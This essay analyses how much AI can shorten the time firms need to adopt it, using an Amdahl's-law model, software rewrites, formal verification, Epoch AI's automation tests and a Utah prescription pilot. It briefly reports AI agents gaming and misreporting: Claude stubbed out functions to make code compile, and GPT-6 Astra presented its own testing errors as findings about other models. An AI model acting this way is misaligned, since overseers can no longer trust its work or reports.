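AI use in half of all work hours is a rough benchmark for heavy use, since electric motors supplied about half of factory power when manufacturing productivity surged. Two projections from the same two years of data reach that point in either eight or 35 years. They differ by only 1.5 percentage points in 2028, which a survey with such wide bounds might not detect, but the difference should be clear by 2030. A share near 11% that year would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while a share near 17% would favour the extrapolators'.

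If the third camp is right, the hours workers spend with AI may matter less than what gets done in them, because AI that did most of a job unattended could raise output while workers reported spending less time with it. The gap between coding and releases is a better test of this view. If agents began to do the work that now holds releases up, the 30% rise in releases should move towards the 180% rise in coding. If coding kept accelerating and releases did not, human work would still be limiting AI's effect, even in the industry that suits it best.

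In McKinsey's business survey, the share of respondents who report a large effect on earnings from AI (6%) is more informative than the share who report any effect (37%). A firm can report some effect after one successful chatbot, but it would find it hard to report a large one without changing how it works. Similarly, the share of tasks for which most workers use AI is now under 3%, and it would have to rise a great deal before use could be called heavy.

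Comparing industries would help separate AI's effect on national productivity from other influences. If AI is responsible for the recent acceleration, productivity should rise most in the industries where it assists the most hours. The industry figures are still too erratic for a firm answer. In administrative and support services, for example, the share of AI-assisted hours in FRED data jumped from 1.6% at the end of 2025 to 8.2% two quarters later, which is more likely to reflect a small sample than a real fivefold increase.

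## How much of the work of adoption AI can take over

In the GitHub data, releases rose far less than coding because people remained the bottleneck. AI adoption could run into the same limit if agents speed up some of the work and people have to do the rest. The work has eight main parts. For the wholesaler that wants AI to handle customer orders, they would be roughly these:

- *Software integration*: connecting the model to the stock and billing systems.
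- *Data preparation*: correcting customer records and removing duplicates.
- *Process redesign*: deciding which orders AI may accept alone and who deals with the others.
- *Training*: teaching staff to work with the new system.
- *Testing*: running it on old orders and looking for mistakes.
- *Contracts*: agreeing terms with the AI supplier, including who pays for errors.
- *Regulatory approval*: satisfying the rules on credit and customer data.
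- *Physical installation*: fitting any new equipment, such as scanners in the warehouse.

### How the remaining work sets a floor

Suppose that adoption takes $L$ years and that AI makes a share $s$ of that time pass $k$ times faster. The new total is

$$T = L\left[(1-s) + \frac{s}{k}\right]$$

The first term is the time that AI doesn't affect, and the second is what remains of the time it does affect. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run with extra processors.

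Suppose adoption takes ten years without AI, and AI makes some of the work ten times as fast. If that work takes up 60% of the ten years, adoption with AI takes 10 × (0.4 + 0.06) = 4.6 years. If it takes up 90%, adoption takes 1.9 years. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Share of the time AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
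| 30% | 8.0 years | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 6.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |

The last column shows the shortest adoption time that greater speed alone can achieve. Starting from 4.6 years, a tenfold increase in speed saves about six months, whereas raising the share of the work AI does from 60% to 70% saves nearly eleven months. Better models would therefore shorten adoption mainly by doing kinds of work that AI can't do now. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect the share to stay low, and the third camp expects it to approach 100%.

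The share refers to elapsed time, not labour. An AI that did 90% of the labour might save little time if the firm, like the insurer settling claims, spends most of the project waiting for someone else.

### Two large programs rewritten in 2026

The best evidence that AI can take over a large share of the work of adoption comes from software. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an unreleased Claude model in May 2026 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

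Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote or corrected a piece of code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the fixes. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. When told to get the code to compile, for example, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones.

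GitHub's project was larger. It moved the program that runs its Copilot agents to Rust, and agents wrote most of the code. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) as a rewrite that nobody could have afforded before agents. The table combines Sumner's figures with Toub's, as reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

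| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,000 lines of old code | Over 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Estimated time without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |
| Cost of AI | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Human role | One engineer supervising | About three weeks of Toub's time, plus a team |

By these estimates, AI made Bun's rewrite about 33 times faster and GitHub's about four to seven times faster. The estimates are the engineers' own, and both companies sell AI coding tools, so the figures may be too high. The projects' different approaches probably explain much of the gap. GitHub replaced one component at a time in a product that people were using, and shipped 135 releases as it did so. The work went through 128 pull requests with human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to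 Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026).

Bun also took much longer to release than to rewrite. The new version passed all its tests on 14 May and Claude Code began using it in June, but on 8 July, eight weeks after the tests, it had still not been generally released. By then the team had carried out 11 rounds of security review, and it has found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced. If a rewrite by hand would also have needed two months of checks, the total time would have fallen from 14 months to about 2.4, a sixfold improvement, compared with 33-fold for the rewrite alone.

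Translating a program is close to the ideal job for an agent. Engineer's Codex explains that the old program serves as a specification for the new one, although agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that let it work equally well on the old and new versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, credits that suite with letting agents automate so much of the work. The wholesaler has no earlier AI system to copy and no comparable set of tests.

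Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months, and worries that boards in government and finance will put off fixing their old software while they wait for this. Bun's rewrite proceeded at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the pace is possible. Whether a bank could match it depends on how well the bank can test its old system, and many such systems probably have nothing like Bun's tests.

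### Testing and machine-checked proofs

If agents write code faster than people can check it, testing becomes the bottleneck. One way around this is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to read it.

In formal software verification, AI has taken over work that very few firms could previously afford. Verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries come from a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude also found bugs that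 had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

However, the guarantees cover only 239 specified entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will exit without crashing or misusing memory.

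A proof of this kind would show very little about whether the wholesaler's orders were right. Software could meet its standard and still give $50,000 of credit to a bankrupt customer, as long as it didn't crash. To rule that out, someone would have to state the credit rule exactly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their point holds for the wholesaler, whose credit rules may exist only in a manager's head.

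### Data preparation, redesign and training

Agents can already do much of routine data preparation, such as matching duplicate records or converting old files to a new format. They can't recover facts that nobody recorded, and they need permission to open the files.

Process redesign needs more judgement. The closest test of that is Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch AI grades models against the requirements it would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

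The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the other models. An agent that misread its own mistakes this way while redesigning a credit department could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

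Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large rise in a few weeks. The models also tended to rate their own output above better human work, so it is risky to rely on them to judge whether their own installation has succeeded.

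AI that scores 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the work alone, and much of the delay remains as long as a person has to find and correct its mistakes. When a model becomes good enough, the change can be abrupt. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The share of adoption time that AI speeds up may therefore rise in jumps that are hard to predict from average scores.

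AI can help more easily with training, because a chatbot can answer questions about a new system at any hour and explain it differently to a clerk than to an accountant. But staff still need time to practise, and people who expect the system to replace them may not want to learn it.

Few firms were using AI agents at scale by 2025. In McKinsey's survey that year, reported by Stanford HAI, the share of respondents whose organisations had scaled up agents was below 10% for nearly every business function. About two thirds or more reported no use of agents, even in IT and knowledge management. The technology industry should find agents easiest to install, but only 24% of its respondents said their organisations had scaled them up in software engineering.

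These figures predate the agents that rewrote Bun, and low use may reflect weak agents as much as slow organisations. Still, they suggest that agents were not yet doing much of the work of their own adoption. Larger companies were more likely to have reached the scaling stage with AI in general. Stanford HAI attributes this to the money and staff that integration requires. If AI greatly reduced those requirements, small firms should benefit most, because they have the fewest people to do the work.

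AI companies also still send engineers to customers, as OpenAI did with John Deere. This suggests that agents can't yet do the engineers' job alone, since these companies have early access to the best models and would presumably use agents to save on expensive staff. But some of the engineers may be there to win the customer's trust or to learn what to build next, so their presence doesn't prove that AI can't do the technical work.

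### Contracts, approvals and equipment

AI can draft a contract in minutes, but the firms signing it still have to decide how much risk each will accept. AI probably saves more time on routine purchases than on contracts that make someone liable for the AI's errors.

Regulatory approval has begun to change in Utah, which in October 2026 let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts a year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

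The stages depend on the number of patients, so a popular service would get through them sooner. With 20 new patients a week, it would reach the 500th in about six months, and with 200 a week, in two and a half weeks. Utah also lets the company operate while it gathers evidence, rather than requiring complete evidence first. Both features shorten the delay, but they result from the regulator's choices rather than anything the AI did.

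The method would be much slower for riskier drugs, because 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If none of the 500 suffered a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 167, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error. AI can't shorten the wait for that many people to fall ill, even though it can analyse the results instantly.

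Utah seems willing to extend the approach cautiously. It had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the acne service as one of three new pilots. The others cover refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. These are fairly low-risk uses in a single state, so they are weak evidence of how quickly AI could be approved to treat, for example, heart disease.

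AI has so far done least for physical installation. It can plan the layout of a warehouse, but someone still has to buy and install the equipment. Stanford HAI reports that the number of industrial robots installed worldwide was flat in 2024 and fell in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most of those robots have nothing to do with language models, but the figures show that excitement about AI had done little by then to increase investment in factory equipment. A law firm can skip physical installation because it already has the computers it needs.

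### A worked example with all eight parts

Since AI speeds up some parts far more than others, it is more realistic to divide each part's time by its own speed-up and add the results. The numbers below are invented for a medium-sized firm that does the parts one after another. They roughly follow the evidence above, with the largest speed-up in software and none in approval or installation.

| Part | Months without AI | Speed-up | Months with AI | Main limit |
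|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 6 | 10 times | 0.6 | Undocumented behaviour of old systems |
| Data preparation | 4 | 4 times | 1.0 | Facts nobody recorded |
| Process redesign | 4 | 2 times | 2.0 | Judgement and agreement among managers |
| Training | 2 | 2 times | 1.0 | Time to practise |
| Testing | 3 | 3 times | 1.0 | Deciding what counts as correct |
| Contracts | 1 | 2 times | 0.5 | Who accepts the risk |
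| Regulatory approval | 3 | None | 3.0 | Law and evidence from real use |
| Physical installation | 1 | None | 1.0 | Equipment and labour |
| Total | 24 | 2.4 times | 10.1 | |

Software integration is the longest part of adoption at first, but AI shortens it so much that approval becomes the longest. Making integration instant would then save only another 0.6 months, while cutting approval to one month would save two. A hospital that needed a year for approval would go from 33 months to about 19. Even a firm with no approval to seek and no equipment to install would go from 20 months to about six, which is slightly more than three times faster but well short of tenfold.

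These numbers are for agents like those of late 2026. If agents learned to redesign processes as well as they now translate code, the firm's total would fall to 8.5 months.

### When the formula misleads

Firms often do several parts of adoption at once, and then the slowest part determines how long the project takes. If an insurer spends six months on integration while it waits nine months for approval, the project takes nine months, and speeding up integration saves no time. If integration took nine months and approval took six, making integration ten times faster would save only three months, because the insurer would still be waiting for approval.

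Firms can also skip steps, which can take the total below the supposed floor. If an agent uses the wholesaler's existing screens, as a clerk would, it needs no new connection to the stock system. Staff don't need training for a task they no longer do. GitHub relied on tests and selective review instead of having a person read every line, which saved a great deal of time but created some risk of missing a fault.

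The formula also assumes that the project would have happened without AI. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing Bun's bugs one by one, because a year without improvements was out of the question. AI made the project possible as well as faster, which a comparison of completion times doesn't capture.

AI can also lengthen the remaining delays by making adoption work easier. Suppose a regulator receives and decides 100 applications a month. If AI makes applications so easy to write that 150 arrive each month, and the regulator still decides only 100, the backlog after a year is 600 and a new applicant waits six months.

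The formula also leaves out new firms that replace slower rivals. This replacement may be slow, since very productive and much less productive firms already coexist within the same industries, as Offsetting Behaviour notes. If customers reliably left less productive firms, the productivity gaps should be smaller.

### Timing adoption in ordinary firms

Most of the strong cases come from companies whose business is software. Engineer's Codex reports that a core team of six engineers at Shopify rebuilt the Shop app in 12 weeks, and that X rewrote its web app in under six months. These companies employ many programmers and can release a new version without a regulator's approval. There is much less evidence on how long integration takes in a hospital or a wholesaler. The timetable in *The AI Transformation Gap Index*, for example, is an assumption.

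The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could record when each part of an AI project began and ended in a few hundred ordinary firms, and repeat the exercise as agents improved. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the time that AI had sped up:

$$s = \frac{1 - T/L}{1 - 1/k}$$

If projects that used to take 12 months took six, and AI made the parts it helped with ten times faster, the share of the work it helped with would be 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If the projects took two months, the share would be about 93%. For GitHub's rewrite, the share is roughly 74% to 89%, on the rough assumption that its agents sped up the parts they handled 33-fold, as Bun's did. A similar share at hospitals and insurers would be strong evidence for the third camp. If the share were below 50%, adoption would still take more than half as long as before, however fast the agents were.

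Firms that let agents install AI may be better organised than other firms, so they might have adopted it faster anyway. An AI supplier could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new customers either an agent or human consultants to do the integration, then measuring how long each customer took to start using the system for real work. The study would also have to count abandoned projects, because leaving them out could make a method look faster than it was.

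Until someone runs such a study, AI suppliers' staffing is a useful indicator. If suppliers needed fewer engineers per new customer each year, without choosing easier customers, agents would probably be taking over the technical part of adoption. Another indicator is the adoption gap between large and small firms, which should narrow if agents are replacing the specialists that small firms can't afford.
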